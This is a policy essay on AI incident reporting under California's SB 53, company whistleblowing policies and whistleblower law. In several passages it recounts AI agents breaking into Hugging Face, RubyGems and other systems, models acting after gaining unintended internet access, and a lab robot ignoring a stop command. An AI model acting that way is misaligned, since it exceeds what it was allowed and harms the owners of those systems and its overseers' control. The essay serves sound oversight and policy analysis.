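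Periodic summaries suit events that matter only in large numbers. Arnold and Llerena favour them for unreleased models, partly because METR and others have argued that summaries remove the incentive to rush an assessment just before a release. Summaries would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a company does not suffer for looking carefully. SB 53 already requires summaries of internal-use risk every three months, though a developer may specify another reasonable schedule, according to National Law Review. But summaries are slow and can hide information. The FDA ended one summary scheme for medical devices in 2019 after journalists discovered that the scheme had kept more than a million reports out of the public database.

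Arnold and Llerena think it especially important that an agency can revise the definition. They expect the events worth reporting to change, because one that surprises everyone in 2026 may be routine and well understood two years later. California moved the other way while drafting SB 53. The July 2025 text would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by rule, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but under the September text an agency could only advise the legislature. Counsel Stack's copy of the reporting section lets Cal OES make regulations, but only on which federal reporting rules are equivalent to California's. A broader power would make the law less predictable for companies, and a future governor's appointees could use it to narrow the definition without a vote.

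These repairs do little about a company that prefers not to look. For such companies, the state needs information from someone else. Arnold and Llerena recommend investigative powers, and Wei and Heim recommend several reporting channels for the different people who may know about an incident. The organisation that an AI agent attacks is an obvious source. Hugging Face knew about its break-in five days before OpenAI said whose agents were responsible.

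### A repaired clause

Suppose a drafter borrowed from several industries and wrote that a developer must send a short notice within 72 hours of receiving information that reasonably suggests its model used a computer system without the owner's permission.

The Hugging Face attack would be reportable under this clause without any argument about deception, injury or catastrophic risk. The break-ins by Anthropic's models would be too, even though a human mistake had given the models internet access. Evidence from outside researchers could start the 72-hour period, so OpenAI could not have waited to confirm what its agents had done at RubyGems.

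But the clause is also much too broad. An agent uses a system without permission whenever it reads a web page whose terms forbid automated visitors, and this could happen thousands of times a day. The drafter might limit the clause to cases where the model got around a technical barrier. That would exclude the web pages and still cover break-ins, but it would also cover some harmless cases, such as an agent that guesses the password to its own user's old account.

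The clause also omits many events. It doesn't cover thieves copying a model's weights, because the model itself has done nothing. Nor does it cover the laboratory robot ignoring a stop command without hitting anyone, because the robot hasn't used anyone else's computer. These events would need their own clauses, which is one reason a good definition is likely to be a list.

### The proposals of 2026

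Arnold and Llerena would first make model theft and loss of control reportable even if they cause no harm. They would also no longer require loss of control or deception for a report. Either could still be enough, but so could an unexpected event, a sign of advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology, or a failure of safety or security. Because a report under the current state laws is short, they think it reasonable to require one for a wide range of events and to keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

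This would remove most of the obstacles that kept the law from covering the Hugging Face attack. The weak point is the word "unexpected". A company that predicted in an internal memo that its agents might escape could argue that the escape was expected, and a careless company that predicted nothing would have to report more than a careful one. The other criteria are better because an outsider can check them more easily.

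Arnold and Llerena also warn against linking reports to risk assessments without setting minimum requirements for the assessments. Without such requirements, a company could avoid reporting a danger by not assessing it.

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a duty to disclose hacks by AI agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it began supporting only after the governor signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development to keep models from getting around a developer's internal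 controls.

The word "could" is an improvement because an incident could qualify without anyone being hurt. The rest of the wording closely fits the incident that OpenAI had just had. It would probably not cover the German wiki, where the agents posted messages on a public site, because there may have been no confidential information to compromise. Theft of weights by outsiders would not qualify either. OpenAI did ask for a longer list of reportable incidents, but its main request was for a duty to monitor, which would help developers notice incidents they now miss.

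Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI company, who said the changes OpenAI requested would burden smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition. He also said the protections might still be needed. His objection applies more to monitoring and cybersecurity, which OpenAI described as expensive, than to a short incident report.

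Legislators did not change SB 53's definition of a reportable incident before the session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI made its request. They passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy on the last day, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the events that companies must report. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), published the same day, still described the law's threshold as a high bar.

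The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, developers would have to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt, and the deadline for most reports would fall from 15 days to two. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that the deadline would be 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks. These recommendations meet part of OpenAI's request and go well beyond it in other respects.

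Dropping the injury requirement would extend the law to escapes like the one at Hugging Face. It would also make the meaning of "loss of control", which SB 53 leaves undefined, much more important. At present, a broad reading of the term matters only when a malfunction hurts someone. Without the injury requirement, that reading would make any malfunction of a warehouse crane reportable if a frontier model was running it. Legislators who adopt this recommendation will need to define the term clearly, especially since the two-day deadline will give companies less time to consult lawyers.

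The recommendations would also reduce companies' discretion. Licensed independent evaluators would assess large developers continuously and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. An evaluator with access to a company's logs might find an incident that the company had missed or decided not to report.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Under this approach, the government trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, but government bodies verify the companies' claims. The report calls on California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it lists how to triage that information among the early choices that will shape the state's handling of risk for years.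 In the invented example, half an hour of sorting made a broad rule workable, which supports the report's emphasis on triage.

Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he welcomes parts of the plan, including incident reporting. But Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would by default take effect only in January 2028. An urgency measure could apply at once if two-thirds of each house voted for it, and a law from a special session would take effect about three months after the session ended. Until a new law takes effect, a developer whose agents break into another company without hurting anyone can still argue that it doesn't have to report the incident to California.

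## How AI companies define a safety concern

An employee who notices a danger at an AI company will usually tell the company first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders with concerns, reports on its page *AI Companies* that three-quarters of the people who won awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the matter internally. The company's own definitions are therefore often the first ones a concern has to meet, and they matter most when no law requires an incident report.

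OpenAI published its policy in October 2024 and replaced it in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower one in December 2025 and has since updated it.

### OpenAI's two categories

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) divides reports into two kinds. One is "misconduct", which covers violations of the law or OpenAI's policies and conduct that creates a health and safety risk in the workplace. It excludes "purely interpersonal issues" unless they raise policy or legal violations. A manager being curt with an engineer is not misconduct, but bullying her is, because OpenAI lists bullying as an example.

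An "AI Safety Concern" is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology "could pose a risk of harm" to customers, third parties or society. The definition sets no minimum number of victims and doesn't require anyone to have broken a rule. The engineer who expects the laboratory robot to injure several people a year would have an AI Safety Concern if the robot ran on an OpenAI model.

She would have fared worse under the earlier version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), which treated an AI safety concern as misconduct only if someone had violated a law or a company policy. Other safety concerns fell under "business or policy decisions", along with product launches, strategic priorities and "other grievances", and OpenAI referred them to the team responsible for the subject.

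The 2026 policy gives safety concerns a process of their own, but a lighter one than for misconduct:

| | Misconduct | AI Safety Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question to answer | Did someone violate a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding on sufficient information? |
| Who handles it | An investigation team | Compliance, with subject matter experts |
| Method | Documents and interviews | A review that OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation |
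| First reply | Within 2 business days, as a target | No stated deadline |
| Later contact | An update within 30 days, in normal circumstances | A notice when the review ends |
| Possible results | Discipline, or changes to policies | A finding that the right people were involved, or escalation as far as a board committee |

Suppose the engineer with the pathogen result works at OpenAI and reports that management plans to release the model anyway. Compliance would check whether the people responsible for the release know about her result. If they don't, the review could be very valuable, because Compliance can take the result to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. But if they know and have decided to go ahead, Compliance may conclude that this is a business or policy decision and that the appropriate people took part in it.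 Nobody has to answer the engineer's question of whether the model is too dangerous to release.

If she instead reports that her manager deleted the result from the safety file, the deletion is probably misconduct, and an investigator would collect the documents and interview the people involved.

A good argument for treating the two reports differently is that nobody is at fault in most disputes about safety, and staff might stop making difficult judgements if each one could lead to an investigation of their conduct. OpenAI also argues that people need a lot of context to evaluate a safety concern, so they should usually discuss it as part of their normal work.

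The boundary is less clear for OpenAI's own safety rules. Its list of misconduct includes "intentional violations" of AI safety policies, while its list of safety concerns includes noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks. The 2024 version did not mention intent. If a team skips a required test because it misread the framework, the violation therefore now probably falls in the category that OpenAI only reviews, not the one it investigates. This is fair to the team, but someone who reports the skipped test may not know whether it was skipped on purpose, which an investigation would normally find out.

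### Disagreement and vague reports

OpenAI asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, reasoned soundly and debated it properly. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

This is reasonable advice for most decisions, since a company could not function if everyone who lost an argument about a launch could reopen it. But two of the three tests concern only intentions and procedure, and well-meaning people can debate a decision thoroughly and still release a dangerous model. An employee who wasn't at the meeting may also be unable to apply the tests, because she has to guess how good the debate was.

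OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is "too vague". An investigation team takes over only if there is a credible allegation of a potential legal or policy violation. "Something is wrong with our evaluations" would probably not be enough, but "my manager removed two failed runs from the safety report on 3 March" probably would.

The warning does not appear in the part of the policy on safety concerns. It would do more damage there, since the first report of a new kind of danger may be vague simply because nobody understands the danger yet. OpenAI also reduces the problem by encouraging people to report potential misconduct even when they are unsure, and by letting Compliance ask anonymous reporters questions through its hotline. In 2024, it asked staff not to investigate concerns themselves, which would have left some of them with little more than a suspicion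 to report. The main text of the 2026 policy no longer includes this request.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that other policies, which were not public at the time, cover other misconduct and legal violations. Reports about the RSP go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer.

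Anthropic released a revised version to its staff in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. The revision added reporting channels and a way to ask informally about a possible violation. An employee who suspects that a delayed test breached the RSP can now ask someone before deciding whether to file a formal report. This is useful because the RSP is long and Anthropic often changes it. However, an employee who gets a reassuring answer may never file a formal report.

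In July 2026, Anthropic described two further channels for other safety matters: an emergency system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services, and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. In its summary, the company mentions confidentiality protections but does not say who must respond to a concern raised in the forum, or by when.

A report of a danger that breaks no written commitment would probably go to that forum. Suppose an Anthropic engineer had noticed, before the break-ins by Claude models, that a supposedly isolated test environment was connected to the internet. To use the noncompliance policy, she would have had to find a commitment in the RSP that the connection violated. If she found none, she could have posted in the forum. That might well have worked, because a colleague could fix the connection quickly and nobody had a reason to keep it.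 A forum is much less suitable if the danger comes from something that management wants to do.

Conversely, trivial matters can count as noncompliance. When Anthropic reviewed its record in October 2024, it found, among other shortcomings, that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late.

The definition of noncompliance also changes whenever Anthropic edits the RSP. The company issued at least four new versions between February and July 2026, the last being *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic and three competitors have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Once Anthropic removes a pledge from the RSP, breaking it is no longer noncompliance. Anthropic clarified in April that it may still pause when the RSP doesn't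 require it, but an employee can't report the company for noncompliance if it chooses not to.

Even when a commitment is written down, people can disagree about whether a company has kept it. In February 2026, the RSP required Anthropic to write a detailed case about the risks of misaligned goals once a model crossed a certain threshold in AI research ability. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. An employee who believed that the model had crossed the threshold could have called the missing document a violation, and Anthropic could have replied that she merely disagreed with its assessment. The stakes were lower than they might have been, because Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

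Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53. This framework covers risks such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Anthropic describes its anonymous channel as specifically for violations of RSP commitments. By that description, the channel would not cover a breach of only the compliance framework, even though the law requires that framework. An unpublished policy may fill this gap.

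In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic stated that its whistleblowing policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy. The policy it later published does not explicitly cover them. OpenAI gave the same answer in the survey, although its policy at the time treated such concerns as business decisions or "other grievances".

### Two meanings of good faith

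Both companies protect people who report in good faith, but they define good faith differently. OpenAI defines it as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that an AI Safety Concern "needs to be further addressed". Anyone who knowingly raises a false or misleading concern acts in bad faith. Anthropic's policy also requires that the reporter have no malicious intent.

Suppose an engineer has documents showing that her manager left a failed test out of a risk report, and she has resented him since he blocked her promotion. Her resentment is irrelevant under OpenAI's definition, but under Anthropic's, the manager could argue that she reported him out of malice. If "malicious" only means trying to hurt someone with a false accusation, the condition adds almost nothing, because she reasonably believes the accusation is true. If it includes wanting to see a disliked manager punished,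 it could exclude many truthful reports. Employees already in a dispute at work can't be sure which meaning the company will choose, so some may keep quiet.

OpenAI's definition is circular, because an AI Safety Concern has to be in good faith, and good faith requires a reasonable belief about an AI Safety Concern. It also leaves out people whose belief is sincere but unreasonable, who are acting in neither good faith nor bad faith as OpenAI defines those terms. The words "needs to be further addressed" could count against an employee who raises a concern again after senior staff have considered and rejected it. The law may still protect people whom a company's definition leaves out.

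### The outside assessments

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with outside experts and sent the company its criticisms. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI's preliminary assessment of the new version, found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 critical ones. AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's.

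AIWI complained that the old policy did not make clear what triggered an independent investigation. The new policy is clearer, but partly because it specifies that safety concerns do not trigger one. AIWI also welcomed the deadlines for replies and updates, but did not note that OpenAI lists them only under misconduct.

AIWI identified several remaining gaps. An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated right of appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. It is unclear how independent Compliance is from executives and from the legal and human resources departments. The policy also doesn't commit OpenAI to the monthly progress updates that AIWI says SB 53 requires.

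The Future of Life Institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five groups. The table gives some of the July 2026 results, along with the overall scores from the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, November 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Overall, July 2026 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
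| Broad but clear scope | 7 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Good faith or reasonable cause | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Investigation process | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

The order of the top three companies means little. In July 2026, the Institute gave OpenAI 0 for two-way communication with anonymous reporters, although OpenAI's policy expressly allows it. It also gave OpenAI 0 for protecting reports to outside authorities about AI risks, although the policy protects good-faith reports to authorities and mentions reporting potentially catastrophic safety issues to California's Attorney General. OpenAI had scored 10 on both items in November, and with the same scores in July its overall score would have been about 6.1, the highest of any company.

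Some items are also too coarse to show differences that matter to someone making a report. Anthropic and OpenAI both get full marks for good faith because the item covers whether a policy protects honest mistakes, not whether it examines motives. xAI gets the same score for scope as Anthropic, although xAI listed only violations of law as covered concerns in the 2025 survey.

Still, Anthropic's scores for investigations were too mixed to describe it as having a narrow policy but a strong process. It scored 10 for the independence, expertise and resources of its investigators, but 0 each for acknowledging reports within a week, giving feedback within three months, and appeals. No company scored above 0 for measuring how well its system works.

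### What the other companies have published

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI. In July, the Future of Life Institute still scored Google on its survey answers, Meta on its survey answers and a harassment policy, and xAI on a survey from the previous winter. Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in December 2025 whether they were willing to publish their policies, and neither responded, according to its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

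Google, Meta and xAI have published only fragments of their policies on raising concerns. As of November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Google's code of conduct described channels for raising concerns and prohibited retaliation. Meta's code mentioned a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that the public could not access. xAI had stated that its employees could go to government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety", which might not cover a danger that would take a year to develop.

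Scores for unpublished policies depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. In the 2025 survey, Google DeepMind said that its confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses limited only public disclosure and explicitly did not restrict reports to regulators. In July 2026, the Institute gave Google 9 out of 10 for such exceptions.

In October, Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had just left Google DeepMind, published a clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and lacked exemptions for protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave. It also stopped applying the restriction to new hires after their employment ends, but it did not change existing contracts. UK law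 voids such a clause to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, but one employee feared that it would still silence colleagues who did not know this or did not want to test it. If there had been a published policy, outsiders could have compared it with the agreement much earlier, although the policy would not have removed the clause.

### A broad definition or a strict process

OpenAI's definition suits unforeseen dangers better than a policy limited to breaches of a safety framework does. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an employee who noticed that the agents had impossible tasks and worried about how they would react could have raised an AI Safety Concern without first identifying a rule that anyone had broken.

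Anthropic's definition works better when a company has made a specific promise and is quietly ignoring it. An investigator can establish whether a required review took place, even if the people who skipped it are reluctant to discuss it, but it is much harder to tell from emails and interviews whether a model is too dangerous to release.

For that reason, OpenAI does not need to investigate every safety concern formally. The more serious weakness of its process is that a review can end without anyone answering the concern. The "right decision makers" may be the people whose judgement the employee doubts. Escalation may not help much, because OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, a power the Future of Life Institute recommends removing. The employee can go to a public authority, but OpenAI (2026) still prohibits staff from revealing trade secrets except in protected disclosures,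 and the details that would convince the public of her warning may well be trade secrets.

OpenAI could fix much of this without narrowing its definition. It could give employees who report a concern a written answer on its substance by a fixed date, and let them take the concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee if they find the answer inadequate. If the dispute is about facts, such as whether someone withheld a test result, an investigator could take over. The committee would have to read some weak complaints, but it could decline repeat complaints with no new evidence.

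Anthropic would have to change more than OpenAI. It could publish its policies for other concerns, and promise a reply and protection from retaliation to anyone who reports a serious danger, even if no one has violated the RSP. OpenAI's current policy is the better starting point, because it is easier to improve how a company reviews concerns than to recover concerns the definition led employees not to raise.

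## What a whistleblower must believe, and about what

An employee whose concern falls outside her company's policy may still be protected by law. Whistleblowing laws forbid employers to retaliate against anyone who makes a protected disclosure. Whether a disclosure is protected depends on its subject and on what the reporter believed.

With AI, most of the difficulty is in deciding what the whistleblower's belief must be about. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but that these employees were worried about risks that were not yet illegal.

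### Three ways to define the subject

Section 43B of the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 contains a list of wrongs. A worker's disclosure can qualify if it tends to show any of these:

- a criminal offence;
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- danger to the health or safety of any individual;
- damage to the environment;
- the deliberate concealment of any of the above.

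Parliament has since added sexual harassment, with effect from April 2026. The wrong can be past, present or likely to happen, and it can take place outside the UK. The worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest.

For AI, the most useful item is danger to health or safety, because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a law and one endangered person is enough. The word "likely" could cause difficulty, because in *Kraus v Penna* (2003) the Employment Appeal Tribunal took it to mean more probable than not, and many of the disasters that AI engineers worry about are less probable than that. But the list requires only that someone be endangered, and a developer that gives the public a model able to explain how to make a pathogen has arguably endangered people already, even if an attack remains improbable.

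Article 2 of EU Directive 2019/1937, the Whistleblowing Directive, covers breaches of EU rules in ten areas, including product safety, public health, environmental protection and data protection, along with breaches that harm the EU's finances or internal market. Conduct that technically complies with the rules but defeats their purpose also counts as a breach. The Directive itself does not protect an employee who reports a serious danger that no EU rule addresses, although member states may extend their own laws to other subjects.

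The US Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal civil servants who disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", whether or not anyone has broken a rule. The act does not cover private employers. The usual reason for the difference, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee has explained, is that public employees look after public money and trust, so the law should encourage them to report more than illegality. That reasoning doesn't fit AI developers well, since they are private companies whose mistakes could endanger the public.

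New York is an exception. Its labour law protects private-sector staff who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to the public, and the state will rely on that law for AI companies, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

A danger standard works best for a new technology because legislators don't have to foresee the particular danger. The drawback is that an employee has to guess how serious a court will consider the danger, whereas she could check a list before she speaks.

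### How likely, how soon and how bad

The leading case on the danger standard concerned police patrols. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that a shortage of officers was making parks and roads around the capital less safe, and the Department of the Interior dismissed her. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court named three factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific:

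- **Likelihood.** A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify.
- **Imminence.** Harm expected soon counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
- **Gravity.** The worse the potential consequences, the more substantial the danger.

In 2010, the same court decided that Chambers's warnings met the standard. She had pointed, for instance, to a busy parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four and accidents had increased. She got her job back the following year. The court treated ordinary traffic accidents as serious enough, which supports Sayidali and colleagues' point that courts have not required a catastrophe under this standard.

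An AI engineer would usually find gravity the easiest factor to argue and likelihood the hardest. Chambers could cite accident figures, but there is no long record of attacks with AI-designed pathogens from which to estimate the chance of another. An engineer might estimate a 2% chance that someone will use a model to kill 1,000 people within a year of its release. *Chambers* doesn't settle whether such grave harm can make up for such a low probability. The court's remark about improbable conditions suggests a minimum likelihood, but a multi-factor test normally lets a strong factor compensate for a weak one.

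Requiring danger to be imminent also disadvantages early warnings. An engineer who objects to a release planned for next month has a better case than one who objects to a research direction that could make models uncontrollable in three years, even though the company could change course much more easily in response to the second.

### Honest belief and adequate grounds

Under most whistleblowing laws, a reporter must actually believe what she reports, and a reasonable person in her position could believe it too. The US Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board explained this "reasonable belief" test in *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), a case under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report corporate fraud. Two employees of a clinical research company had reported colleagues for falsifying trial data. The board judged reasonableness by what a reasonable person with the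 same training and experience would have believed on the same facts. The employees did not have to prove fraud. An employee may also report a violation that she reasonably believes is about to happen.

Whether a belief is reasonable depends partly on the whistleblower's training, which can help or hurt their case. A software engineer who sees a model produce a detailed laboratory protocol may reasonably believe that it is dangerous, but a virologist on the safety team would be expected to notice if one of the steps would never work.

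A whistleblower who makes a reasonable mistake about the law may also be protected. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), a lecturer in England had reported a colleague for what he believed was incitement to racial hatred. The remarks concerned religion, which the offence did not then cover. The Court of Appeal held that his belief could still be reasonable. This matters to anyone judging whether an event was a critical safety incident, because lawyers disagree so much about the term.

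British law also requires more of a worker who reports outside her workplace. A worker who tells her employer must reasonably believe that her information tends to show a listed wrong. If she goes to a regulator, she must also reasonably believe that her allegations are substantially true and that the matter falls within the regulator's remit. An engineer with one alarming test result could safely tell her manager at once, but would be wise to repeat the test before writing to a regulator.

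### How specific a report must be

A reporter can have good grounds for her belief and still write a report too vague to count. The main British authority is *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018). Ms Kilraine, who worked in education for a London council, had complained in one letter of inappropriate behaviour and "repeated sidelining" without describing any incident. The Court of Appeal held that a report needs "sufficient factual content and specificity" to be capable of showing one of the listed wrongs, and that her letter did not have enough.

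The court also held that a statement can be both information, which can be protected, and an allegation. Tribunals had read an earlier case as treating the two as mutually exclusive, so that a mere allegation could not be protected. That case contrasted a nurse who says that the wards have not been cleaned for two weeks with one who says only that the hospital is breaking health and safety rules. In *Kilraine*, the court added that context can supply the facts missing from the second nurse's statement. If she takes her manager to the ward and makes the accusation while pointing at used needles on the floor, it is specific enough.

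At an AI company, the statement "our testing is a joke" would probably fail, while "the model completed eight of the ten steps in the pathogen test on 3 March, and the release plan lists no safeguard against it" would probably pass. "We can't release this" might also pass if an engineer says it while showing her manager the test results.

Under both decisions, an employee should describe what she saw but does not have to name the right statute. *Sylvester* can seem more lenient because the board abandoned an earlier requirement that a report relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the types of fraud listed in the act, but that requirement concerned the link between the facts and the law.

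### The two groups of employees in SB 53

California's general whistleblowing law protects any employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. SB 53 kept that protection and added a wider one for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee may also report that her employer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. She can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

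The protection for everyone else is broader than it seems, because SB 53 created new violations to report. According to LawAI, any employee can report that a large developer has made materially misleading statements about its safety framework or is not complying with it. If a company promises in its framework to have safeguards against its models helping with biological weapons, a receptionist who learns that it will skip them can report a violation. Without that promise, she would have only a danger to report, and the law would not protect her for reporting it.

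The danger standard is much narrower than the federal one because the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. LawAI calls the threshold of more than 50 casualties unprecedented and contrasts it with New York, where significant harm to even one person can be enough. The threshold applies to the size of the possible disaster, not the expected number of victims. A 2% chance of 1,000 deaths could qualify if a court accepts 2% as a material risk. A nearly certain accident that would kill 40 people does not qualify, although its expected death toll is about twice as high (40 rather than 20).

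The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* asked for an early draft to explicitly protect employees who report a danger that turns out to be smaller than they thought. The enacted law does not include this protection, but "reasonable cause to believe" seems to cover a reasonable overestimate. An employee who carefully works out that about 40 people could die has no such defence, because she doesn't believe the danger reaches the threshold. She might be safer writing that "many people" could die, but her report would be less useful.

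SB 53 also sets a lower standard for using a large developer's anonymous internal channel than for protection from retaliation. A covered employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith, meaning honestly, that there is a danger. But LawAI points out that if her name leaks and her employer punishes her, she has a claim under the act's retaliation rule only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief.

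### The argument over "covered employee"

It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI considers a broad reading that includes anyone with responsibility for information security, since stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident, and a narrow reading that covers only staff who work on catastrophic risks. It thinks most employees whose work relates to safety are likely to be covered, but a court may have to decide. Until then, employees have to guess whether they are covered before they report.

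Contractors are outside both groups unless a court treats them as employees. This omission is serious because developers often use contractors to attack and evaluate their models, which leaves some of the people most likely to discover a dangerous capability without protection. Early drafts covered contractors and board members, but legislators removed them between 2 and 5 September 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press. It also found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees.

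The main purpose of SB 53's danger provision is to protect predictions of catastrophe. The San Francisco Public Press goes too far in treating these as an exception in a law that otherwise protects warnings only after harm has occurred. Most of the law's critical safety incidents do require harm, but the list of incidents helps define who is covered, not what covered employees may report. The law requires employees to have reasonable grounds for their belief, but not proof. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, is therefore right that they would have to show more than a good-faith belief in the risk. Luskin's stronger objection is that the law doesn't make clear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority".

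There is a reasonable case for protecting only a narrow group. LawAI acknowledges that the people responsible for these risks are probably the best placed to assess them, so their reports should be better informed. The companies mainly worried about secrets and publicity. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, the number who might use them unfairly would become very high. A legal violation is also easier to check than a danger, so legislators could sensibly protect anyone who reports a violation but only specialists who report a danger.

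These arguments support limiting who is protected, but not this narrowly. The reasonable-belief test already filters out uninformed reports, whoever makes them. SB 53 already protects safety staff, who are among the people who know the most secrets, so excluding a payroll clerk does little for confidentiality. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to the press or a competitor. As for the volume of reports, the AI Whistleblower Initiative estimated that only hundreds or low thousands of people would be in a position to make them. If California kept the group narrow, it could at least add contractors who do the same work as covered employees, and let employees find out whether they are covered before they need protection.

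### Article 87 of the EU AI Act

The EU added AI to the areas of law already covered by its Whistleblowing Directive. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the Directive has applied to reports of infringements of the Act since 2 August 2026. Before then, an employee had to fit her concern into another covered area, such as product safety or data protection.

Some dangers are also infringements of the AI Act, even though Article 87 has no danger standard. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. If a company plans to release such a model with a serious biological capability and no safeguards, the release would probably breach that duty. The employee can report the plan before the release, because the Directive covers potential breaches that are very likely to occur.

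The protection therefore has the same gaps as the Act, including the postponement of the high-risk rules and the doubt over models that a company uses only internally. The Directive reduces the effect of these gaps by requiring only that a reporter have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and within the Directive's scope. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers the Hugging Face break-in, so it would be hard to call an engineer unreasonable for believing that it covers a similar incident she reported. The Directive also protects contractors, former staff and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work.

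### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would extend protection to whistleblowers at private AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with five colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and it sets no minimum for computing power, revenue, deaths or damage. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers. No contract could waive these rights, and a successful claimant could get their job back with double back pay.

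The bill protects reports of two kinds of problem, and the reporter needs only a reasonable belief that one exists. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, so an engineer could report badly protected model weights before anyone took them. An "AI violation" is either a violation of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

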